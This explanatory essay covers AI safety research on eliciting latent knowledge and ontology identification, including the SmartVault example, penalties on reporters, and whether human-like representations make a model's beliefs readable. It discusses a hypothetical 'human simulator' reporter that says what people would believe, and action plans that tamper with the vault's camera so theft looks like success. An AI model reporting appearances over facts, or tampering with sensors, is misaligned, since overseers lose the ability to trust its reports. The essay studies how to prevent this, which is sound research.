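# Human-like representations and the problem of reading a model's beliefs in human concepts

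## What is ontology identification, and why is it hard?

Ontology identification is the problem of finding how the variables in a trained model's picture of the world correspond to human concepts. An ontology is the set of variables and concepts that a person or a model uses to describe the world. A chess player describes a position in terms of pieces, threats and open files, while a chess program may use numerical features that nobody has a name for. Any model that predicts well uses some ontology, but no engineer chose it. Training adjusts a very large number of internal settings until the predictions are accurate, and it doesn't require the model to use the same concepts people do.

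The mismatch matters most when a model tracks facts that its users cannot check. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that a security camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has swapped the diamond for a copy. The computation behind the forecast must account for the swap somewhere, and the owner wants to know about it. But the owner would ask about "the diamond", and the model may have no variable that corresponds to that word, and may instead have many variables about light, glass and carbon.

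One proposal for narrowing the gap between a model's representations and human concepts is to train the model so that its representations are organised like human ones. If the model groups and separates things as people do, the correspondence with human concepts should be easier to find. To judge this proposal, we need to know how researchers measure the organisation of a representation and what would count as finding the correspondence.

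### Representations and similarity

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in numbers from the layer before and passes on new ones, called its activations, which change with the input. The network's representation of an input at a given layer is the pattern of activations that encodes it there. For a photograph of a lizard, the pattern might be a list of a thousand numbers, which we can picture as a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

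Engineers train a network by changing its parameters, the settings that determine how each layer transforms what it receives. They change them so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. A regularizer is a penalty that they add to this loss, so that training minimises the sum

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty,

where the constant λ sets how much the penalty counts. Among solutions that do the task equally well, the sum favours the one with the smaller penalty. A common choice is the sum of the squared parameters, which discourages large values. Human-alignment training can use the same device, with a penalty that draws the network's arrangement of things toward the human arrangement.

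A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from a network's activations without changing the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, lists logistic regression as a common choice of probe and parts of speech as a typical target. In the linear form used in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the probe computes Wh + b, where h is the vector of activations, and training sets only the weights W and the offset b. Training requires examples with known answers, which are easy to get for parts of speech but very hard to get for facts that nobody can check.

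A similarity matrix is a table of how alike a system treats each pair of items in a set, with a row and a column for every item. For a network the entries come straight from the representations. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used the cosine similarity

S_ij = (x_i · x_j) / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖),

where x_i and x_j are the activation vectors for images i and j. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The arrangement of items that the whole table describes is the similarity geometry.

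Nobody can read such vectors out of a person, so psychologists infer the human table from choices. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The choice is easy with a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and it is evidence that cat and dog lie closer together than either does to the candelabra. People differ when the pictures show a knife, a table and a candelabra. The largest collection of such choices, described in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023), contains 4.70 million choices from 12,340 participants about 1,854 objects. Showing every possible triplet even once would have taken 1.06 billion choices, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that places each object on 66 dimensions, such as how colourful it is or whether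 it has to do with animals. The similarities between objects follow from their positions. The model predicted about 64% of choices, while the most any model could achieve is roughly 68%, because participants disagree with each other. When the same person saw the same triplet again a little later, they made the same choice about 86% of the time, which suggests that part of the disagreement between participants reflects real differences in how they see things.

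A network can take the same test. The two images with the highest cosine similarity count as its matching pair, and the third is its odd one out. Researchers can also skip the test and correlate the network's similarity matrix with the human one, a method called representational similarity analysis. This method compares layouts and ignores scale. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens it to comparing the street plans of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo.

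Networks often represent things differently from people in ways that their accuracy does not reveal. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) found that a standard image classifier placed lizards near certain plants and fruits because the pictures shared textures, colours or backgrounds, whereas people grouped lizards with other animals.

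Ontology identification means finding which variable inside the model, if any, is the one people have in mind when they say that the diamond is in the room. A similarity geometry, by contrast, describes how items lie relative to one another.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the example usually used to illustrate the problem, an imaginary building called the SmartVault that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work out how to operate all the machinery, so an AI system operates it. The system's central component is a predictor, a model that takes the camera's images so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the forecast images look good, and a search procedure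 tries many candidate sequences to find one whose forecast they would approve.

Most of the interesting sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One may stop a burglar, while another may leave a replica on the pedestal or make the camera display an old picture of the diamond, and the forecast images for both will look equally good. Nothing in the search favours the plan that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would help for a while, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible, but they don't rely on it. A sophisticated enough plan might get past any fixed set of sensors, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own control system is already in a bad position.

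*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers a model that predicts what a camera will show. If the model correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond *because* somebody has tampered with it, the model's computation must reflect the tampering, and in that sense the model knows about it. The paper does not formally define knowledge. It relies on informal signs, namely that some feature of the computation reliably accompanies the fact and that the model predicts better because of it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows in this sense, including facts its overseers cannot check.

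The obvious first attempt is to add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Training the reporter requires correct answers, which people can supply only for scenarios they understand. For instance, they might let a weak AI system run the vault, one whose attempts at tampering are crude enough for anyone watching to notice. They would hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these easy scenarios also does so in hard ones. This is reasonable because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, and reading that inference from its internal state seems like the natural way to answer.

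### Two reporters, one loss

To see how the hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which others, along with the probability of each node's values given the nodes that feed into it. Given the values of the observed nodes, one can use the net to calculate probabilities for the rest.

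The predictor's net has nodes for the actions, for the first part of the video and for the second part, and many others in between, which may represent anything from the voltage on a wire to a burglar's location. The predictor takes the actions and the first part of the video as given, infers the rest, and outputs what it infers about the second part. A human labeller, who has a different net, sees the actions and the whole video, infers the values of nodes such as "where the diamond is", and uses those values to answer the question.

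A direct translator is a reporter that maps the predictor's own beliefs into human concepts. For each node in the human's net, it uses a function to compute the node's value from everything the predictor has inferred about its own nodes. It then answers from the human nodes as a human would. Suppose the human has one node for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space whose value is whatever occupies that point. The function searches the points for the diamond and sets the human node accordingly. If it finds the diamond in the bag, the reporter says so, whatever the camera shows.

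A human simulator copies only the actions and the video, including the forecast part, from the predictor and feeds them into the human's net. It then runs the inference a person would run on seeing that video and answers with what that person would conclude. If the video shows a diamond and nothing looks wrong, it answers that the diamond is there.

The direct translator and the human simulator get the same training loss if people and the predictor both understood what happened in every training scenario. Let z be everything the predictor has inferred, v the video, a the actions and q the question. The direct translator computes some function T(z, q), and the human simulator computes some function H(v, a, q). The label y is the answer a human gave after seeing v and a, and the training loss is the sum of the discrepancies between a reporter's answers and the labels. H always matches y because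 H is the procedure that produced y. T also matches y on this training set because T reports what happened, and the human's answer was correct. Both reporters therefore have zero loss, and gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its loss, could arrive at either one.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If a labeller once mistook a replica for the real diamond, H, the human simulator, reproduces the error and T contradicts it, so H now has the lower loss. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this aside, arguing that careful procedures might remove the errors and that the problem is hard enough without them.

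If training does produce the human simulator, the owner is no better off than without a reporter. The search will find plans that a person would approve on seeing the video, and the reporter's answers will favor them too. Later work such as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still describes the problem in terms of these two reporters.

### The worst-case standard

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no one expects a real model to be a tidy Bayes net. They can still assume one because they require a training strategy to work in every plausible situation, a standard they describe as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible situation, including how the predictor and the human reason, in which the strategy might fail. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that situation, and the breaker answers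 with a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may still object that the situation is implausible or contradicts itself. If that objection fails, the strategy is rejected.

A counterexample therefore only has to be plausible, not likely. But the breaker can only use cases where the model understands the question and knows that its answer is wrong, and where the answer is indisputably wrong. For example, the breaker can use a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one, but not a thief who replaces it carbon atom by carbon atom over many years, since people could argue about whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues call this restricted problem the narrow version of ELK.

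They are this strict because they fear a method that works on systems of human ability may break down soon after systems pass that level, perhaps with little warning and little time to find another. They would like a method that works whatever the predictor has learned. Christiano put the chance that such a solution exists at perhaps 50%.

Under this standard, a method is defeated if it may yield a bad reporter for at least one plausible predictor, however rare such predictors are. A defeated method can therefore still be a partial answer. Christiano and colleagues consider penalties on a reporter's complexity or computation. All of these are defeated, but the researchers think the penalties make the human simulator harder to sustain and narrow the range of situations in which training would prefer it. If they were given a powerful system tomorrow, they would train many reporters under different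 penalties and distrust any plan if even one reporter reported tampering. Training a predictor toward human-like representations could also be a partial answer if it makes the bad cases rarer, even if some conceivable predictor defeats it.

### From better labels to different ontologies

The two reporters agree on the training data, so Christiano and colleagues look for data on which the reporters disagree. They continue this search through several rounds of the game, and it leads them to ontology identification.

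*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* first proposes having a trusted person operate the vault, try to deceive other people who are watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the vault's camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong and incurs a higher loss. But a bad reporter that makes the best inferences possible within the human's Bayes net avoids this penalty, because it checks all hundred vulnerabilities and matches the operator's labels. It fails only when an attack depends on something missing from the human's picture of the world, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that would look harmless to any person.

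The builder replies that AI assistants could expand people's understanding by helping them do science faster and learn about transistors themselves. The counterexample is that gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computing power than anything resembling science. For example, training a system that can explain to a biologist why a given protein folds as it does might take much more computing power than training a network that predicts how proteins fold. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the computing power needed to train the predictor, because developers would have a strong incentive to skip a more demanding one. Within that limit, human understanding could lag behind what the predictor has learned.

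So the builder proposes that people directly adopt what gradient descent learns. An automated search would find the change to the human's Bayes net that most improves its predictions, and people would then use the improved net to answer questions. Ideally the change would add transistor physics and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the net that predicts best may have no such nodes, or may keep their labels while changing what they mean. A person using it could predict the video very accurately and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

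At this point more knowledge no longer helps, because the person already has all of it in a form that does not connect with the question. Christiano and colleagues use the term ontology identification only for the special case of ELK in which the learned model simply performs inference in a probabilistic model, that model corresponds in some way to the human's, and the main challenge is to work out the correspondence. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their work, described the core difficulty similarly, as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Other difficulties fall outside this special case, especially models that themselves learn or do goal-directed search while they run. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether ontology identification made up 50% of what was left of ELK or 5%.

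They do give a reason to think the correspondence can be found. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the program, enough computing power to run it, and a way of turning its states into video. Discovering its rules without the program might have taken us tens of thousands of years. With it, we could watch ourselves walk about, see which parts of the code changed, and perhaps find the right interpretation much sooner. Once found, it might be obvious. But it is hard to specify how anyone would recognise the right interpretation of an arbitrary program, in terms exact enough to turn into a training loss. If the criterion is inexact, a reporter may satisfy it by simulating people.

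### Three kinds of mismatch

The difficulty of finding the correspondence depends on how the model's ontology differs from ours. In the textbook case, from physics, the model works at a lower level than people do. People think in terms of solid objects and liquids while the model represents atoms, or people think in terms of known particles while the model represents vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful for building examples but don't consider it very likely. They add that it would be a relatively favorable case, because scientists are good at tracing how large things are built from small ones and a suitable regularizer would have a fair chance of picking out the right translation.

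A model could also work at a higher level than people do. It might make long-range forecasts from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without any variable for what a particular person believes or wants. It could still use those principles to predict what individuals will say when necessary. A reporter might then rely on these predicted statements, which are easy to access, and never find the variables that are relevant to the facts.

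The three authors worried most about a mismatch too messy to count as either. The model's heuristics might be tangled up with its factual beliefs, or it might reason from a mass of correlations with no hierarchy, and people might lack the words for most of what it does. They pointed to large language models, in which researchers could identify some structures but could not make out many others. They wrote that the models might use mostly human concepts that nobody had yet located, or that part of the processing might be alien and have no short explanation. They considered the optimistic story plausible but thought that nobody knew enough to rely on it.

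That judgment suggests that the proposal for human-like representations would help most if training could steer a model away from the messy kind of ontology. A method for translating descriptions of atoms into descriptions of furniture would be less relevant.

### Earlier statements of the problem

The question first arose before the SmartVault, about an agent's goals rather than its reports. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum picture in which atoms are not basic objects, and perhaps do not appear at all, its goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc proposed a map φ from the states of the new ontology to those of the old, so that the old utility function U could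 score new states as U(φ(state)). The map should make each model as good as possible at simulating the other. In a small test, an agent whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor of four squares learned that the corridor had five. The computed map sent each end to the matching end and split the middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares, so the agent still had the goal of standing at the right-hand end. Christiano and colleagues call this the first write-up of ontology identification they know of, and think that counterexamples like their own would defeat the method in the worst case.

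The page *ontology identification* on Arbital, a former online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, describes an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond can be defined exactly as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The problem persists even with this definition and unlimited computing power, because the agent's best predictions come from some program that forecasts its webcam data, and no general rule exists for getting from an arbitrary program of that kind to the number of diamonds in the world. Asking for *pictures* of diamonds is easy because the program outputs pictures, but an agent with that goal would arrange for its webcam to receive pictures of diamonds.

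John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* traces the difficulty to human concepts. People care about things they infer and never observe directly, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. These things are latent variables in a person's model of the world, and it is hard to say which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to them. Some may correspond to nothing, in which case even a perfect translator would have nothing to report. For example, a person can care about the happiness of ghosts.

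Christiano and colleagues regard Wentworth's problem as essentially the same as theirs, except that they ask only for correct answers to clear-cut questions and set aside the ghosts and the border cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later narrows the problem in a different way. In its formal version, each question refers to a variable in a single causal model of the environment, so there is no mismatch between ontologies.

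### A vault with two variables

Two variables are enough to capture most of what makes the SmartVault difficult. Let D be 1 if the diamond is present and 0 if it is gone. Let C be 1 if the camera shows the diamond and 0 if it does not. A direct translator reports D. A human simulator reports C, because the camera is a person's only evidence.

| D | C | What has happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
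|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The diamond is safe and in view | present | present |
| 0 | 0 | A thief has taken it in plain sight | gone | gone |
| 1 | 0 | The diamond is safe but the camera has failed | present | gone |
| **0** | **1** | **The diamond is gone and the camera shows it anyway** | **gone** | **present** |

The case that matters is D=0, C=1, because the human simulator raises no alarm. When D=1 and C=0, it raises a false alarm, which the owner can settle by opening the vault. A search for plans with good-looking forecasts also tends to lead to D=0, C=1, since the plan looks exactly like success on camera.

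People can supply correct labels only where D and C agree. Those labels require a reporter to answer "present" when both variables are 1 and "gone" when both are 0, but they don't determine its answer when D and C differ. Four rules fit the labels: report D, report C, report "present" only if both are 1, or report "present" if either is 1. All four have zero loss, and more labels of the same sort would not change that. Only the rule that reports D and the rule that requires both to be 1 give the right answer when D=0 and C=1. A probe with access to both variables could also learn any of the four rules from the same labels.

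One label from the situation D=0, C=1 would rule out reporting C. But only someone who knew about the theft could supply that label, and a human simulator can then imitate what that person knows. So C is best understood as whatever the best-informed person available would conclude, with the camera as the simplest case.

The toy example simplifies the problem by supplying D directly. A real predictor may represent the diamond's presence as a combination of thousands of activations that nobody has written down, while any reporter can read the forecast image from the output.

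## Why would human-like representations make beliefs easier to read?

Human labels cannot decide between a direct translator, which reports what the predictor believes, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude, because both can fit the labels perfectly. Something else has to tip training toward one of them. The argument for human-like representations is that cost can do this, and that a predictor with human-like concepts makes the translator cheaper. In steps:

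1. A direct translator is costly when the predictor's ontology differs from the human one. It needs a function that computes each human concept from the predictor's variables, and these functions become more complicated as the ontologies diverge.
2. Human-alignment training brings the predictor's ontology closer to the human one, which makes the functions simpler.
3. Among reporters that fit the labels equally well, training is more likely to find a cheaper one, and it needs fewer labels to do so.
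4. A reporter trained on a human-aligned predictor is therefore more likely to be the direct translator, and so to answer honestly.

The conclusion requires the translator to be simpler than the human simulator, but the premises establish at most that the translator becomes simpler than it was.

### Penalties on complexity and on computation time

Christiano and colleagues looked for a regularizer that would penalize the human simulator more than the direct translator. They add this penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the loss on the reporter's answers. If the labels contain no mistakes, training should end with whichever reporter has the lower penalty.

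One candidate penalises the reporter's complexity, for instance through the sum of its squared parameters. A human simulator needs a person's whole model of the world, a way of reasoning with it, and a way of extracting the video from the predictor. A direct translator only has to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, without modelling how the concepts relate to one another. The difference in complexity should grow if engineers train a separate reporter for one narrow question, such as which places contain diamonds, because the translator then defines only a few concepts while the simulator still needs the entire human model.

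The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator's complexity can keep increasing with no obvious upper limit. To count the people in a room, a translator might have to start from rigid bodies, molecules, atoms or fields, and each more detailed level makes the translator more complicated. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this example realistic, and physical detail eventually runs out, but they think other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

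The Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by fixed rules, provides a precise example. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain changes in these counts with objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells. A simulator has to store how the objects behave, so its complexity grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is the simpler reporter.

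The other candidate penalises computation time. A human simulator has to carry out a human inference from the video to answer even one question, whereas a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. A large predictor is a problem here too. If it has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question, and in the Game of Life it has to check every cell of a pattern. But the simulator may also need more time, because it makes the best inferences it can and hard inferences take a lot of computation. The translator can skip that computation because the predictor has already done it.

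So the counterexample only works if the inferences needed during training are fairly easy. The simulator then needs a bounded amount of computation, and translation takes more than that if the predictor is large enough. Some inferences are hard, such as recovering a message encrypted with a strong cipher. But the predictor may be unable to decrypt the message either, in which case the translator has no advantage. For the penalty to work, the predictor would have to know the answers in the training scenarios, and a simulator would have to need a great deal of computation to reach them. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset, and they found this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones.

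Another defect of penalising time alone is that the fastest reporter may be a table of stored answers to the training questions, so designers need to penalise complexity as well. The essay *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* argues that the human simulator could still score better than the translator under both penalties unless designers adjust the combination very carefully. Any extra complexity in the translator counts against the computation it saves.

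### Where human-alignment training enters the comparison

In both counterexamples, the person stays the same while the predictor becomes larger or stranger. Human-alignment training would instead make the predictor's representations more human-like. The ELK problem allows this, because Christiano and colleagues let the builder change how the predictor is trained, provided the resulting model runs about as fast and predicts about as well as the original.

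If the training led one layer of a large model that tracks atoms to encode the objects that people recognise, the translator could start from that layer and ignore everything beneath it. In the Game of Life, for example, if a predictor had an activation that marked each five-cell object, the translator would not need to store the pattern. The model would still be large and would still track atoms, but the difficulty of translation would depend much more on how far its most human-like layer is from human concepts than on its total number of variables.

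A very large predictor might lack such a layer even with the training, but the training might raise the size at which the problem begins. Christiano and colleagues expect that size to vary anyway. As a caricature, they suggest that a method that works on tidy predictors of up to 10⁹ parameters might work on a messy real one of up to 10¹², because most of the real model's parameters would not be part of one unified picture of the world.

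The following numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison. The units could be parameters, computing steps or a weighted sum of both.

| Predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Penalty picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human-alignment training | 3,000 | 1,000 | simulator |
| Human-alignment training, simulator unaffected | 400 | 1,000 | translator |
| Human-alignment training, simulator also cheaper | 400 | 200 | simulator |

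Without human-alignment training, the penalty does harm because it favours the simulator by 2,000 units. If the training is added and nothing else changes, the penalty favours the translator by 600 units.

The size of the gap matters once labels contain mistakes, which count against the translator alone. The translator still has the lower total loss as long as

λ × (simulator cost − translator cost) > extra answer loss from mistaken labels.

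Suppose the answer loss is the share of labels that a reporter contradicts, and λ is 0.0001. The simulator's total is then 0.1, and the translator's is 0.04 plus the share of labels that are wrong, so the translator has the lower total if fewer than 6% of the labels are wrong. Raising λ widens this margin, but if λ is too high, the reporter with the lowest total is one that ignores the question and always answers "present".

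Needing fewer labels would also make labeling mistakes less of a problem. Christiano and colleagues note that if 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, any error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable, whereas getting a billion labels without a mistake would require an error rate of around one in a billion. They expected an honest reporter to need many labels in the hardest cases, because translation in those cases is complex relative to the predictor. Human-alignment training is meant to reduce that complexity.

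There is some evidence that human-like representations help a model learn from few examples. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared 491 computer vision models and found that the models most like people and the models least like them both learned better from small amounts of data than those in between. They had predicted this U-shaped relationship from an information-theoretic analysis, and they conclude that human alignment is often sufficient for learning from limited data but not necessary. The U shape is a slight problem for the argument, because a model that starts out very unlike people might get worse at learning from few examples at first as training makes it more human-like.

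A larger difficulty in applying the result to reporters is that learning quickly from a few labels helps only if the reporter learns the right thing. In the two-variable vault, a predictor that makes both D, the diamond's presence, and C, what the camera shows, easy to read would let a reporter learn either one from a handful of labels. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues warn that a method for reducing the number of labels needed must not itself favour the human simulator.

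### Human judgment may get cheaper too

The example in which the translator wins assumes that human-alignment training does not change the simulator's penalty. But a network trained to match human judgments also learns something about how people judge. If this gives the predictor most of what a simulator needs, the simulator's penalty might fall to 200 units, as in the last row of the table. Training would then still favor the simulator, because its penalty would be lower than the translator's, even though the translator's has also fallen a lot.

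A reporter could reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour even without human-alignment training. Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor needs a good model of this kind anyway if people are part of the world it forecasts. They think reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter train together. They didn't make it their main counterexample, because a reporter that builds its own model of people is a simpler case, and measures that only block reuse wouldn't prevent it. Reuse is a more pressing concern with human-alignment training, which could add to the model of people that the reporter would reuse.

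Another of their examples shows how working out a person's belief can take less computation than working out the fact. A robber tampers with the vault's camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. At the moment of tampering, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that the owner will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter under pressure to save computation can output "present" at that point and stop.

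One response would be to penalise any reporter that is useful for predicting people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a scrambled human simulator that could pass this kind of test. It can do badly on the test's prediction tasks, and unscrambling it can be much harder than learning to predict people from scratch. It therefore gives no advantage in predicting people, so the test cannot distinguish it from a direct translator.

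Whether human-alignment training shrinks the human simulator or the translator more depends partly on what the training supplies. A human simulator needs both human concepts and the inferences that lead people from what they see to what they believe. Suppose that 300 of its original 1,000 units are for concepts and 700 are for inference. If the training supplies only the concepts, the simulator still needs 700 units, more than the translator's 400. To bring the simulator down to 200, the training would also have to supply most of the inference.

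The effect depends on which human judgments the predictor is trained to match. People who compare photographs will group a good replica with the real diamonds, so a predictor trained to agree with them will represent the two as similar. This makes it easier to read how a scene looks to people, but may make it harder to read whether the diamond is there. Judgments from people who had been told which stones were replicas would have the opposite effect, at least for the kinds of deception those people understood.

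The result also depends on how much the simulator needed to begin with. A predictor that has learned from a great deal of human behaviour may already forecast people's conclusions very easily. In that case the simulator might have needed only 200 units all along, and reducing the translator's requirement from 3,000 units to 400 would not be enough.

Researchers could test the argument in a simulated vault where they know the facts. They would train two predictors that differ only in human-alignment training. For each, they would train one probe to read whether the diamond is present and another to read what a person would conclude, using scenarios in which the two differ. They could then compare the labels, parameters and computation each probe needs to reach the same accuracy. For the argument to hold, human-alignment training must make the diamond probe require less of these than the other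 probe, not just less than it did before.

### Ontology translation as a linear map

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives a formal account of translating a model's features into a person's. Lang and Forré want to infer what somebody values from feedback that may rest on false beliefs. They motivate this with an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of it. An observer who knew that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball could attribute their approval to grasping, and would not reward the hand for hovering.

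Let x be everything that happens in an episode and o what the person observes. The person thinks in terms of certain features, such as whether the diamond is present. Let f(x) be the list of the features' true strengths, b(o) the list of strengths that the person believes them to have, and w the list of how much the person values each one. Then

true value of the episode = f(x) · w,
the person's feedback = b(o) · w.

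In a vault where the only feature is the diamond's presence, f(x) is D and b(o) is C.

The model has features of its own, which may be the activations of a large neural network. Let F(x) be its features for what happens in the episode, and B(o) its features for what a person would believe on observing o. A linear ontology translation is a matrix M that turns the model's features into the person's for every possible episode:

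M F(x) = f(x).

Lang and Forré add a further condition, that the translation respects what people believe from their observations. The same matrix must satisfy

M B(o) = b(o)

for every observation. The model therefore has to encode the fact that a diamond is present and somebody's belief that it is present in the same format, so that one matrix can read both.

If such a matrix exists, the model's features can express any values the person might have, using the weights v = Mᵀw, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. Then F(x) · v = M F(x) · w = f(x) · w, which is the true value of the episode, and in the same way B(o) · v equals the person's feedback. Engineers wouldn't need to know M, because they could fit v directly by training a linear probe on B(o) to predict the feedback. They could then apply the same probe to F(x) to evaluate what really happened.

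This can still go wrong if several choices of v match all the feedback but disagree about some episodes. Lang and Forré call this disagreement the ambiguity. There is no ambiguity if, for every possible episode, F(x) is a weighted sum of the vectors B(o), because the value of the episode is then the same weighted sum of the person's feedback. Each of the person's features that can occur must therefore be one that the person sometimes believes is present.

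In their example, an evaluator judges computer code by four features: whether it has a security vulnerability, whether it has a syntax error, how simple it is and whether it is valid. One of the four pieces of code the evaluator sees contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator misses it and believes that the code is merely valid. Since the evaluator never believes that any of the code is vulnerable, the feedback gives no information about the value they place on vulnerabilities, and an inferred set of values might even reward them. Adding a fifth piece of code that is also valid and vulnerable removes this ambiguity if the evaluator notices its vulnerability, even though they are still wrong about the earlier piece. The difference between the feedback on these two pieces is exactly the value the evaluator places on vulnerabilities.

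Applied to the vault, the theorem implies that feedback on a safe diamond and on a theft in plain sight is enough to learn how much the owner values the diamond. The probe then correctly classifies a hidden theft, although labels from the same two situations could not teach a reporter to tell D from C. This is possible because the theorem assumes separate features for what happened and for what people believe, a separation that a reporter would have to learn.

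Another of their examples shows how human-like structure can remove ambiguity. A hand moves on a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The person watches from below and cannot tell a scene from its upside-down mirror image. If the model's weights may treat the two scenes differently, they can add a reward for pressing in one scene and subtract the same amount in the other, and no feedback will reveal it. If the weights must treat rotated and mirrored scenes alike, as people presumably do, the ambiguity disappears. This supports the idea behind human-alignment training, though the constraint here is an exact symmetry known in advance, whereas that training uses a similarity geometry estimated from human choices.

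The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The person's values must be a weighted sum of features, and the feedback must be available as exact numbers. The translation must hold exactly for every episode, including those that would fool people, so the model must be capable enough to recognise what happened. The features must also be informative. A model with a single feature called "goodness" would trivially satisfy the definitions, but anyone who could specify that feature would already know the values they were trying to infer.

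In the theorem, a complicated matrix M also works as well as a simple one, so the theorem cannot show that training would find a translator before a simulator. It also doesn't require a human similarity geometry. Multiplying the model's activations by any invertible matrix A may change their cosine similarities greatly, but the translation M A⁻¹ still works. Human-alignment training would help in this setting if it created a linear translation where none existed, or if it brought facts and human beliefs into the same format.

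Experiments have to establish whether real models meet these conditions. Lang and Forré find some encouragement in sparse autoencoders, which map a language model's activations linearly onto features people can interpret. They consider the belief features B(o) the most speculative part of their proposal. To obtain them in settings where the person lacks information and better reasoning would not help, engineers could run the same model on only what the person sees. Elsewhere they might instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training. It is unclear whether such an instruction would change the model's internal features or only its answers. Lang and Forré suggest testing the approach first on artificial evaluators whose features and beliefs the researchers have specified.

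## How much do models and people share without special training?

Human-alignment training is most useful if models start out with some human concepts but not all of them. It would add little if ordinary training already gave a predictor human concepts, and a penalty on the similarity geometry might be too weak to instill them if the predictor had none. Two well-known hypotheses imply that the overlap between models' and people's representations is large or will become large.

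### Two hypotheses about convergence

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world decomposes into low-dimensional summaries that most or all minds will use, however those minds work. Its main proponent is John Wentworth, who wrote *The Pointers Problem*. A gas, for example, contains an enormous number of molecules, but anyone who wants to predict its effect on the rest of the room needs only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure. If the hypothesis is right, "tree" and "diamond" are summaries of the same kind, and an AI system that learns to predict the world should find them too.

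If the hypothesis is right, a predictor probably has some variable, or some simple function of its variables, that corresponds to the diamond, and the messy ontologies that worried Christiano and colleagues should be rare. A reporter would still have to find the right variable, since the predictor may well have another for what people will conclude. The evidence for the hypothesis is also incomplete. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the hypothesis in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). They argued that its theorems did not yet support the claim that different minds arrive at the same summaries, and that there had been few experiments.

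The Platonic representation hypothesis is about neural networks and is easier to test. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues describe each representation by its similarity matrix, so two networks converge when their matrices become alike, even if their individual activations are very different. They expect convergence because fewer representations can support many tasks than a few, because larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and because, they think, deep networks favour simple solutions.

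Under this hypothesis, a larger predictor should become more like every other good model, and Huh and colleagues argue that networks are also becoming more like brains. For ontology identification, this is the reverse of the counterexample in which translation gets harder as the predictor grows. But under the hypothesis models converge on reality, and people's picture of reality is incomplete, so a predictor that outgrew human understanding might approach the human ontology for a while and then move past it.

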